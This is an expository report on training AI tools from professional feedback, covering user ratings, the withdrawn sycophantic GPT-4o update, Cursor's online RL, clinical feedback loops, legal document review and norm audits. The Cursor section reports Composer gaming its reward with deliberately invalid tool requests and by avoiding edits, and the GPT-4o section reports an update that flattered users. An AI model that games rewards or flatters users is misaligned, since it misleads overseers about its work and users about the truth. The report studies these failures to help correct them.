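In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to notice this. They planted errors in 500 good answers in four ways, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one.

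This part of the result is unsurprising because the feedback explained how to fix the error. In a smaller test, merely telling the models that something was wrong raised the larger model's success rate by only 3.4 points and the smaller one's by about 10.

The more important finding is that the model used as a judge often failed to choose the corrected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error, and had a strong model judge which answer was better. For the larger model's answers, the judge chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. In real conversations, it did so 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. It did worst on errors that a similar model couldn't fix without help, and improvements in style influenced its choices.

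The figures for real conversations are uncertain because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic test of whether an answer had fixed the problem. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. Biased judging might explain part of the drop that Liu and colleagues found on WildBench, but it wouldn't explain why the same kind of judge gave higher scores with feedback on MT-Bench.

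The finding suggests that a reward-model filter like Jin and colleagues' may discard corrections that experts made because the model lacked their knowledge. If a rheumatologist corrects the name of a rare antibody, the reward model may score the smoother original higher. The transcript and the patient's records are a better check on corrections of fact. Feedback that only expresses a taste may not apply to other users. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question.

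### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user feedback making a commercial model worse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns, so adding a new signal can change the model's behaviour even if the others stay the same.

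In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the existing signals and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. Raising their share to 30% makes the flattering answer win by 6.9 to 6.8, even if nobody meant to favour flattery.

OpenAI's account is less certain than the arithmetic. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, but that the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to relying too much on short-term feedback.

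The trial with a small group of users couldn't expose a fault in the ratings, because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The expert testers' unease was independent evidence, and OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such signals even when user tests look good.

A scribe could go wrong in much the same way. If a doctor says during a visit that the pain is probably reflux, she may prefer a draft that states reflux as the diagnosis to one that lists other possible causes. She rates the draft that day, but a missed heart condition may take months to appear.

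### A coding model that trains on live use

The coding tool Cursor retrains its models on users' reactions much faster than any scribe vendor is known to. Its first such system decided when to suggest the next change to a programmer's code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

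0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new version about every five hours. The software turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result if nothing has become much worse. In live comparisons, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

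The model also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Composer uses tools to do things like read files, and the training system at first discarded any example with an invalid tool request. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model began to make invalid requests to avoid the penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

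Both tricks have likely counterparts in clinical notes. A developer might exclude every draft that a clinician deletes entirely, because the reason for the deletion is hard to know. A model trained by reward would then receive no penalty for its worst drafts. A scribe could also avoid corrections by leaving out difficult statements, and clinicians are known to miss omissions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use, because real users have work to do and complain when it goes badly. This is convincing for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for a note, which can be wrong and still read well. Fast retraining also conflicts with a quarantine for poisoned feedback. Composer's developers want data from the current version of the model, but feedback held back for several weeks comes from an older one.

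### Retraining on notes the model helped to write

The first model learns from clinicians who developed their habits without it, but later versions learn from clinicians who have been reading the model's drafts for months. These clinicians' corrections are no longer independent evidence of what they think a good note contains.

Researchers first studied this kind of loop in models that predict patients' outcomes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the data that later models learn from. Even a good model can cause trouble. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die, and a model's warning leads to treatment that saves half of those 40. A new model trained on the latest records would put the risk at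 only 20%. If doctors then treat these patients less urgently, the death rate rises again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this kind of retraining "naive model replacement".

Akhil Vaid and colleagues measured the effect in simulations based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. I.M. Matters (2023) reports that a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly marked as low-risk, after a single retraining. Another death-prediction model, built after a model for kidney injury, lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because doctors' responses to the kidney model had changed the records. According to HealthDay (2023), no way of updating the models worked in every situation.

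Measured accuracy won't always fall, either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines harmful models whose measured performance stays good. If a model predicts that certain patients won't benefit from an operation, and surgeons stop offering it to them, those patients will do badly and the prediction will look right.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classifies such loops, and at least two of its types apply to scribes. In a sampling loop, some groups gradually drop out of the data, as when specialties stop using the tool because its drafts suit them badly. In a model loop, the training data depend on decisions that people made in response to the model's earlier output, as is the case with every signed note that began as a draft.

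An invented example shows how far a model loop can go. Suppose clinicians who write without AI would hedge in 30% of notes, and a scribe also hedges in 30% of its drafts but can't tell which notes need it. Clinicians add a missing hedge 60% of the time, because leaving it out could get them sued, but delete a needless one only 10% of the time.

Of all drafts, 70% have no hedge. Clinicians want one in 30% of these drafts and add it in 60% of the cases where they want it, which is 12.6% of all notes. The other 30% of drafts have a hedge. Clinicians don't want it in 70% of these drafts and delete it in 10% of the cases where they don't want it, which is 2.1% of all notes. So 30 + 12.6 − 2.1 = 40.5% of signed notes contain a hedge. If the next model imitates the signed notes and clinicians keep editing in the same way, the share of notes with a hedge keeps rising.

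| Rounds of retraining | Drafts that hedge | Drafts in which clinicians change the hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 62.0% | 11.2% |
| Eventually | 72.0% | 10.1% |

The scribe ends up hedging in 72% of notes, although no clinician's habits have changed. The edit rate falls by almost a third, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the drafts. If the clinicians were equally likely to correct both kinds of mistake, the share of hedged notes would stay at 30%.

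Preference learning doesn't avoid the problem. At the start, the training data would contain six added hedges for every deleted one, and the two would balance only when 72% of drafts hedged. Misra and colleagues' theory doesn't reveal the problem either, because it assumes that the odds of editing one text into another, rather than the reverse, match how much better the second text is. Under that assumption, anything people don't bother to delete counts as something they want, so these clinicians' edits imply that the ideal model hedges 72% of the time.

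Real clinicians' habits would probably shift too, and after a few years a hospital might have no one left who knows how often its doctors used to hedge.

A developer can slow the loop by recording which version of the model wrote each draft and by starting each round of training from the original model instead of the latest one. Neither step restores the missing independent evidence. To get that evidence, clinicians would have to write a small random share of notes, perhaps one in 50, without seeing a draft. In the example above, clinicians would still hedge 30% of the time in those notes, and the gap between 30% and 72% would be obvious. This would take each clinician a few minutes of typing every couple of days.

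## Learning from lawyers: document review, contract tools and confidentiality

Lawyers were training models through their ordinary decisions long before doctors began editing AI-drafted notes. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Many companies use technology-assisted review, in which a classifier learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are relevant, then ranks the rest.

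The side that holds the documents trains the classifier, and the classifier's rankings affect which documents the other side sees. The other side therefore has good reason to ask whose judgment the classifier has learned, and judges have ruled on such disputes since 2012.

### How lawyers train the classifier

Suppose customers accuse a manufacturer of fixing prices, and its lawyers have to search 1,050,000 emails. In continuous active learning, probably the most widely used method, a lawyer first marks a few emails as relevant or not. A classifier then scores the remaining emails by how closely they resemble the relevant ones, and the software puts the highest-scoring emails in the lawyer's queue. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) introduces a version that can start from a single relevant document.

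A document in the queue might say "let's match their offer" but concern a house that the sender wants to buy. When the lawyer marks it as not relevant, the classifier adjusts its scores and the queue changes. The cycle continues until the lawyer rarely finds anything relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) covers a lawsuit over insulin prices in which the plaintiffs wanted the review to pause once relevant documents made up 10% or less of several batches in a row. The judge preferred to leave the stopping point open until the review was under way.

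By the end of the review, the manufacturer's lawyers may have read 150,000 emails and left 900,000 that nobody has read. Someone has read almost every document they hand over.

Researchers judge a review by its recall, the share of relevant documents that it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) measured both in the public experiment that they later used to study reviewers' mistakes. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Two teams used technology to answer five mock requests, and read an average of 1.9% of the collection per request. Law students and professional reviewers marked samples, which Grossman and Cormack used to estimate how well these reviewers would have done if they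 had read everything.

The technology-assisted reviews averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, compared with 59.3% and 31.7% for the manual reviews. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack chose these two teams out of 11 because they seemed most likely to show an advantage, and Cormack had worked on one of them. The study is good evidence that a well-run technology-assisted review can match or beat manual review, but not that a typical one does.

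Cormack and Grossman (2014) compared three ways of training the classifier, using a simulated reviewer on eight review tasks. Letting the classifier choose which documents the reviewer marked next took less reviewing than choosing them at random.

### Who should do the marking

Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck was apparently the first judge to approve technology-assisted review. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), he described a process in which a senior partner or a small team marks a few thousand documents to train the software, whereas the most junior staff do the marking in manual review. With continuous active learning, junior staff do the marking again, because the classifier learns from everyone who works through the queue, often contract lawyers hired for a single case.

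A 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave shows how much this can matter. Keeling's *Results Are In* describes the test, which compared two reviews of about 45,000 difficult documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. One review combined continuous active learning with a team of 24 people. The other used aiR, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity. aiR learns what is relevant from a lawyer's written instructions instead of marked examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an earlier study of GPT-4, had tested the same approach using the kind of review protocol that lawyers already write for human reviewers.

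An expert then marked a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the earlier decisions, and found 73 relevant ones. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI tool had found 88% of the relevant documents and the human team 64%. The AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the human team spent 1,123 hours. The AI tool's precision was lower, at 29% compared with the human team's 39%.

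Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and attributed most of the gap to the contract reviewers, who had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. That is about 25 of the 73, nearly as many as the 26 that the human team missed in total. The classifier had put 97% of the relevant documents in front of the reviewers, but this was not very impressive, because they had read three quarters of the collection. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the AI tool's selections that the contract reviewers also considered relevant, the tool's recall fell to 59.5%, slightly below the human team's.

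They also trained their own classifier on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions. To measure how well the reviewers and the classifier each agreed with the expert, they divided the number of documents both sides considered relevant by the number at least one side considered relevant. The contract reviewers scored 0.322, and the classifier scored 0.361. A classifier can do better than the reviewers it learns from because it learns the patterns in their decisions, and a tired reviewer's mistakes don't follow much of a pattern. But if all the reviewers misread the request in the same way, the classifier will learn their mistake.

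The difference between 0.322 and 0.361 is small, especially with only 73 relevant documents, and Cormack and Grossman were testing a method they had developed. On its stricter setting, the AI tool agreed with the expert more than either, at 0.421. Careful instructions from one lawyer may be better training material than thousands of hurried decisions, or this lawyer may just have happened to interpret the request as the expert did.

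The expert's view also changed. Cameron reports that Redgrave showed him the AI's reasons for thinking that some documents he had rejected were relevant. Of 151 close calls, he changed his mind on ten and moved six more to "borderline". He may have been correcting mistakes, or he may have been swayed by a fluent argument. Redgrave had no second expert to check the changes, and didn't test whether the AI could also persuade him to reject documents he had accepted.

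*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, a separate study by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared the same tool's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a real case. The tool's recall was 89% and its precision 85%, but it did less well at sorting documents by issue. These figures measure how closely the tool reproduced the reviewers' judgment, including any mistakes they made. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted that no legal authority had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are relevant.

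Companies also choose which reviewers' decisions to train on. In the insulin case, Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, wanted the option to train only on decisions that had passed a quality check towards the end of its review, while the plaintiffs wanted it to use every decision. Checked decisions should contain fewer mistakes, but the company's own lawyers would do the checking and could narrow what the classifier marks as relevant. Grossman, as an expert in the case, advised against "cherry-picking" training examples. eDiscovery Today reports that the judge ordered Express Scripts to use all reviewers' decisions for most of the review. To switch to checked decisions later, the company would have to notify the plaintiffs and get their agreement or a ruling.

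### What the other side gets to see

In *Da Silva Moore*, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL of discriminating against female employees. MSL had about three million emails to search and originally proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to approve a limit before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would leave out.

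MSL's senior lawyers marked the documents that trained the software, beginning with a random sample of 2,399. They agreed to show the plaintiffs all of these documents and how they had marked them, including those they considered irrelevant but not those protected by legal privilege. The plaintiffs also influenced the training by supplying keywords that led MSL to mark another 4,000 documents, and they could mark the first sample themselves for two topics the parties had added later. MSL would then correct the software over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, and finish by checking a random sample of the documents the software had ranked as irrelevant.

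This is far more than a doctor can learn about the edits behind an AI scribe. The plaintiffs still objected, partly because the two sides had never agreed on what counted as relevant. Peck replied that the plaintiffs' own requests defined relevance, that they could see and challenge MSL's marking, and that only about 5% of disagreements between reviewers involve close questions. A district judge later upheld his orders, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

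Peck's second point is stronger than his third. The 5% figure came from Grossman and Cormack's research, in which a senior lawyer had already set the standard, so the figure is little evidence of who should set it.

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 paper shows how much can depend on that lawyer's interpretation. They examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They considered 65% plainly relevant, such as an email in which someone planned to be "shredding" until 11am, and only 4% debatable. In the other 31%, a reviewer could reasonably have rejected the document if the senior lawyer's guidelines hadn't settled the matter, so many of these rejections could have been correct under a different lawyer. For example, the senior lawyer on one request had decided that automatic warnings about full mailboxes were relevant to document destruction.

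### The elusion test

The usual final check is an elusion test, in which a lawyer reads a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones the review has missed. In the price-fixing example, the manufacturer's lawyers have left 900,000 emails unread. They read a random 2,400 of them and find 12 that are relevant, or 0.5%:

relevant documents missed ≈ 900,000 × 12 ÷ 2,400 = 4,500

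If the reviewers have found 45,500 relevant emails and missed an estimated 4,500, the estimated recall is 45,500 ÷ (45,500 + 4,500), or 91%. The sample could easily have contained a few more or a few fewer relevant emails by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed emails is about 2,300 to 7,900, which corresponds to recall between 85% and 95%.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers correctly marked all 150,000 emails they read. In the Redgrave test, the elusion test for the human team's review suggested a recall of 100%, because the sample of unread documents contained nothing relevant. The errors were among the documents that reviewers had read and rejected, which an elusion test doesn't cover. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, lists five results from another real review in which the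 test overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but the calculation is still clearly flawed.

Magistrate Judge Gilbert's order (2018) in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a lawsuit over the price of chicken, requires the side that hands over documents to check its review by sampling 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read. A lawyer who knows the case then marks all 3,000, mixed together, without knowing whether or how each was marked before.

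The table applies this approach to the price-fixing example. The results for the first two groups are invented, and the third group uses the earlier sample of 2,400.

| Group | Emails | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 45,500 | 500 | 455 | 41,405 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 104,500 | 500 | 50 | 10,450 |
| Nobody read | 900,000 | 2,400 | 12 | 4,500 |

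Recall is now 41,405 ÷ (41,405 + 10,450 + 4,500), or about 73% instead of 91%. Reviewers read and rejected most of the missing emails.

Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. The parties also have to consider what the missed documents contain, because recall gives an email that admits to price-fixing the same weight as a routine price list. In the insulin case, the judge ordered Express Scripts to use the same validation method, and ACEDS reports a similar ruling in litigation against Uber. But in July 2026, the parties in a case involving the healthcare payments company Zelis listed the validation method among their unresolved disputes in a *Joint Status Report* (2026).

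Neither test can show whether the standard of relevance was fair. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers count an email about a competitor's prices as relevant only if it mentions an agreement. They mark "their new price list is out, so let's hold ours" irrelevant, and the classifier learns to rank such emails low. If the lawyer who checks the final sample shares this view, the review will pass the test.

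Suppose the customers' lawyers read the same 2,400 unread emails and consider 24 more of them relevant. By their standard, the sample contains 36 relevant emails, the review missed about 13,500, and the recall from the elusion test is 77% instead of 91%, even though the emails and the classifier are the same.

The customers' lawyers would need to see the rejected emails to make this argument. They could have seen them in *Da Silva Moore*, but the chicken protocol doesn't give the other side the text of documents the expert considered irrelevant. It gives them the newly found relevant documents and a table of how the expert marked every document in the sample. The expert can be someone who worked on the original review. The company can refuse training examples that the other side suggests beforehand, subject to a ruling by the court or its special master, an outside specialist who helps run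 the case. The special master was Grossman, whose research and advice have shaped much of this field.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep irrelevant documents private, since these may contain trade secrets or personal matters. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote a legal research institute that considers disclosure of training and validation documents one of the most contentious issues in technology-assisted review. As a compromise, a special master could read a few hundred of the documents the company's lawyers marked irrelevant and decide whether the lawyers had defined relevance too narrowly, without showing the documents to the opponent.

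### Contract tools and "standard" terms

A contract tool also learns from lawyers' decisions, but there is no final sample to check. The Spellbook and Harvey tools described earlier mostly adapt to one lawyer or firm. If such a tool learns that a firm rejects unlimited liability, the firm can compare that with its own policy. When a tool labels a term "market standard", that is much harder to check.

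Lawyers' edits to contracts are partisan because lawyers work for one side. Suppose a draft limits a software supplier's liability to 18 months of fees. A lawyer for the supplier would change this to 12 months, and the same lawyer would change it to 24 if she represented the customer. Both edits would be correct, but they would teach an AI contract tool opposite lessons. If the developer doesn't record which side the lawyer represented, the tool will learn to favour whichever side uses it more.

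Large firms can also skew the idea of a normal contract. Suppose a vendor collects 1,000 software contracts, 800 from large firms and 200 from small ones. A 12-month limit appears in 90% of the large firms' contracts and 30% of the small firms'. That is 780 of the 1,000 contracts, so the tool could reasonably describe the limit as standard. But if small firms handle 60% of such deals in the market, the true share is only 54%. The developer could correct for this with the same weighting methods as for clinicians if it knew how many deals each kind of firm handles.

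Even perfectly representative data would show only what people signed. A small customer may have accepted the 12-month limit because the supplier refused to negotiate. If a contract tool labels that limit standard, the next customer's lawyer may not object, and her client's contract will become further evidence that it is standard. Lawyers have always relied on their sense of what is normal in the market, but a shared tool could make this feedback loop faster and harder to notice.

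Before relying on such a claim, a lawyer should ask the vendor how many contracts and firms it is based on, how old the contracts are, which industries they cover and which side usually drafted them. A vendor that can't answer these questions may still have a useful drafting tool, but its "market standard" could reflect little more than the habits of its largest customers.

Some contract tools rely on former practitioners instead of customers' edits. LawFuel's *Lawyers Are Training AI to Do the Work They Used to Hate* (2026) reports that dozens of lawyers have left large firms to become "legal engineers", who build legal judgment into software. One of them helped Norm Ai create a tool that reviews credit agreements in bankruptcy cases in about 15 minutes, work that used to take a junior lawyer 50 to 100 hours. When a clause is ambiguous, every customer who uses a tool like this may be relying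 on a few people's reading of it.

### How confidentiality limits the training data

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association warns that a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs could reveal one client's information to people who work for another, even if only lawyers at the same firm use it. Lawyers generally have to keep all information about a client's case confidential, so they need the client's informed consent before entering it into such a tool. A general clause in the lawyer's standard contract isn't enough, because the client has to understand the specific risks. The opinion is advisory, and the states set the binding rules.

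Suppose a law firm represents a supplier that always asks for a 12-month liability limit but privately accepts 36. The firm's successive edits show how much the supplier will concede. If a shared model is trained on those edits, a customer's lawyer who later negotiates with the supplier might get a suggestion to hold out for 36 months. Removing the supplier's name won't help much if only three companies sell the product. Doctors' edits can also reveal private facts about patients, but a patient rarely has an opponent who uses the same AI scribe.

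Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises lawyers to check whether a vendor keeps clients' data or trains models on it, and whether to notify the client. The supervising lawyer also needs to understand how the tool works and where it fails. Lawyers who follow this advice will often choose one of the many vendors that promise not to train on their work.

Technology-assisted review loses little from this restriction, because a classifier has to relearn much of what counts as relevant for each lawsuit anyway. Cormack and Grossman's classifier needed only 2,000 decisions and trained in eight seconds, after the software had spent up to an hour converting the documents into numbers. A company can train a classifier on its lawyers' decisions in one case and delete it afterwards.

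Confidentiality limits a general legal model much more, because the model needs examples from many clients and the best ones are protected. The developer can use public contracts and court records, but public companies' filings over-represent large deals, and court records over-represent relationships that ended in disputes. It can also ask clients for consent, but a large company with its own legal department can evaluate that request more easily than someone facing eviction. A large firm can train a private model on its own work if its clients agree, but other lawyers won't benefit.

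The developer can also hire lawyers to write examples or mark the model's answers, as Harvey did for Tenet. These lawyers can use what they learned in practice as long as they don't disclose clients' information. But two of the legal engineers whom LawFuel profiles had each spent only about three years at a large firm, and they may know the routine work of junior corporate lawyers better than the judgment of a senior partner. Developers who want a model to draft well for tenants, small businesses or criminal defendants will probably have to seek out and pay the lawyers who represent them, because otherwise little of those lawyers' everyday work will reach the training data.

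## Auditing which norms the model has absorbed

A norm audit tests which professional norms the feedback data contain and which ones the trained model follows. Developers can't tell this just from knowing who supplied the corrections. For example, a contract tool that learned mostly from large firms' edits may have picked up their liability limits, their punctuation, or both. To run an audit, the developer writes down the norms that matter, looks for them in the data, tests the model before and after the update, retrains it without particular groups' corrections, and asks people who supplied no corrections to judge the differences. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, though often on chatbots rather than clinical or legal tools.

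### Writing the norms down first

The list comes first because almost any change looks reasonable afterwards. If the model hedges more after an update, someone will say it has become more careful. But if the developer wrote down beforehand that the scribe shouldn't hedge when the doctor has ruled out a diagnosis, they can check whether it does.

The reasons clinicians gave Guo and colleagues for editing drafts, such as billing codes and legal protection, are a good source of norms to audit. For each norm, the developer decides whether every draft should follow it, whether the model may adapt it to the user, or whether the model must not learn it.

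| Norm | Treatment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge a diagnosis when the doctor sounded unsure | Follow | Clinicians in the specialty |
| Keep the patient's own explanation of her symptoms | Follow | Patients and clinicians |
| Use bullet points or paragraphs | Adapt to the user | Each clinician |
| Strike out non-compete clauses | Adapt to the jurisdiction | Lawyers who practise there |
| Add minutes or diagnoses that nobody mentioned, to support a bill | Must not learn | Regulators and billing auditors |
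| Suggest a concession that another client made in private | Must not learn | Clients and bar regulators |

The last column matters because the norms affect more people than those who edit the drafts. It seems sensible to give clinicians the final say over medical content and patients a veto over wording that casts doubt on them. Reasonable people could divide this authority differently, but the developer should at least record who had the final say on each norm and who objected.

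### Reading the feedback data

Nobody can read tens of thousands of edits, and someone who reads a few hundred will mostly notice what they already expected. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose the norms instead. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a model judges answers by them. The inverse method starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce those choices. For clinicians' edits, the signed text would count as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one.

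Their software shows a language model each pair and asks for rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software then groups rules with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group. The model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, either picking the answer the rule favors or marking the rule as irrelevant. The software keeps the rules that help reproduce people's choices. By default, it drops any rule that applies to less than 10% of the pairs.

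An auditor of clinical notes would have to lower that cutoff. Only 4.1% of the edits in the Irvine content analysis changed how certain a statement sounded, so the default setting would probably discard a rule about hedging even if clinicians followed it consistently.

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on choices they had generated from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and it often recovered rules close to the originals. They also took a set of human judgments and reversed them all, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. A model given the extracted rules reproduced 61% of the reversed choices in pairs that the method hadn't used to find the rules, compared with 34% without them.

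In real chatbot feedback, people chose overly long answers slightly more often than not. Other norms varied between datasets. A rule that put neutrality ahead of information matched 58% of the relevant choices in the PRISM dataset but 41% in Chatbot Arena.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can match people's choices without being the reason for them. Different lists of rules can also fit the same data equally well. For example, "prefer accurate wording" and "avoid liability" might both explain a thousand edits that add "likely".

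In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature from examples, for instance "uses emojis". The researchers keep the name only if it also predicts where the feature appears in other pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

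The features show what a model could learn from the data, even before anyone looks at what people preferred. If no two answers differ in hedging, the data can't reveal a preference about hedging. This is a particular problem with edits, because the draft and the signed note differ only where the clinician changed something. Wording that everyone leaves alone never shows up as a feature, even if half the clinicians dislike it.

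Movva and colleagues analysed seven public datasets and found that the preferences in them often conflict. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in several other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because people preferred the unsafe alternative. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. A scribe built on a model trained on such comparisons may hedge too little at first, in which case clinicians who add hedges are partly undoing the effect of earlier annotators' preferences.

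The names of the features can mislead. Answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse in one dataset, but Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. An auditor who read only the feature's name might have concluded that the raters disliked environmentalism.

The checks on this method are fairly strong. The features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing when predicting people's choices. Some raters had explained their choices in writing, and a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Movva and colleagues also swapped the winner and the loser in 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where one answer refused a harmful request. Training a reward model on the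 altered data raised its score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and barely changed its other scores. The team reports finding over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, though they were testing their own method.

Developers can also correct the list of norms by reading the data. In one dataset, raters on average strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Developers who see a split like that should probably let the model adapt to the user.

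Jeong and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on real clinicians' edits when they were developing their categories. The autoencoder worked better when it sorted a language model's descriptions of the apparent intention behind each edit instead of the notes themselves. In an audit, however, the language model's guess about why a doctor wrote "low suspicion for lupus" becomes part of the evidence, and the guess may be wrong.

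### Testing matched cases before and after the update

A model may not learn a norm even if it is common in the training data, so the developer gives the old and new versions the same cases and compares their drafts. The standing instructions and other settings have to stay the same, or the test will also measure the effect of changing them.

The most useful test cases are pairs that differ in one feature. An auditor could take the transcript of a real visit and change only the doctor's remark, from "you don't have lupus" to "I doubt it's lupus, but let's repeat the test". Other pairs could differ only in the patient's insurer or sex, or in which side of a contract the lawyer represents. If the model repeatedly writes that a woman "claims" to be in pain but that a man in the matching case "has" pain, it has learned a norm it shouldn't have.

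Suppose the old version hedges in 20% of drafts and the developer wants to detect a rise to 26%. The usual formula for the number of cases per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.26. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The required sample is therefore 7.84 × 0.3524 ÷ 0.0036, or about 770 cases per version.

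The formula is for independent samples, in which each version drafts different cases. If both versions draft the same cases, the developer may need far fewer cases. If the new version adds a hedge in 8% of cases and drops one in 2%, about 220 cases are enough. If it adds a hedge in 20% and drops one in 14%, the net rise is still 6 percentage points, but the developer needs about 740 cases.

Testing many norms at once creates false alarms. With 40 norms and a 5% error rate for each, about two will seem to have changed even if none has. The developer can either divide the 5% by 40, which raises the number of cases needed from 770 to about 1,600, or use new cases to retest any norm that seems to have changed.

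Even a real rise from 20% to 26% could be good or bad. In this invented example, the doctor left the diagnosis open in half the cases and ruled it out in the other half.

| | Hedges when the doctor left it open | Hedges when the doctor ruled it out | Hedges overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Update A | 47% | 5% | 26% |
| Update B | 35% | 17% | 26% |

Update A reports the doctor's uncertainty more often, while update B adds doubts that the doctor didn't express. A developer who looked only at the overall figure couldn't tell them apart. With 770 cases per version, each half has 385, which is enough to detect either 12-point change.

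The auditor also has to decide what counts as a hedge. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections. In 9,891 of them, clinicians replaced a passage that contained hedging before or after the edit, and the average passage grew from about 13 words to 20. Longer passages can contain more hedging words, so the share of diagnoses with a hedge is a better measure than a count of hedging words, which could rise even if the clinicians were no less certain.

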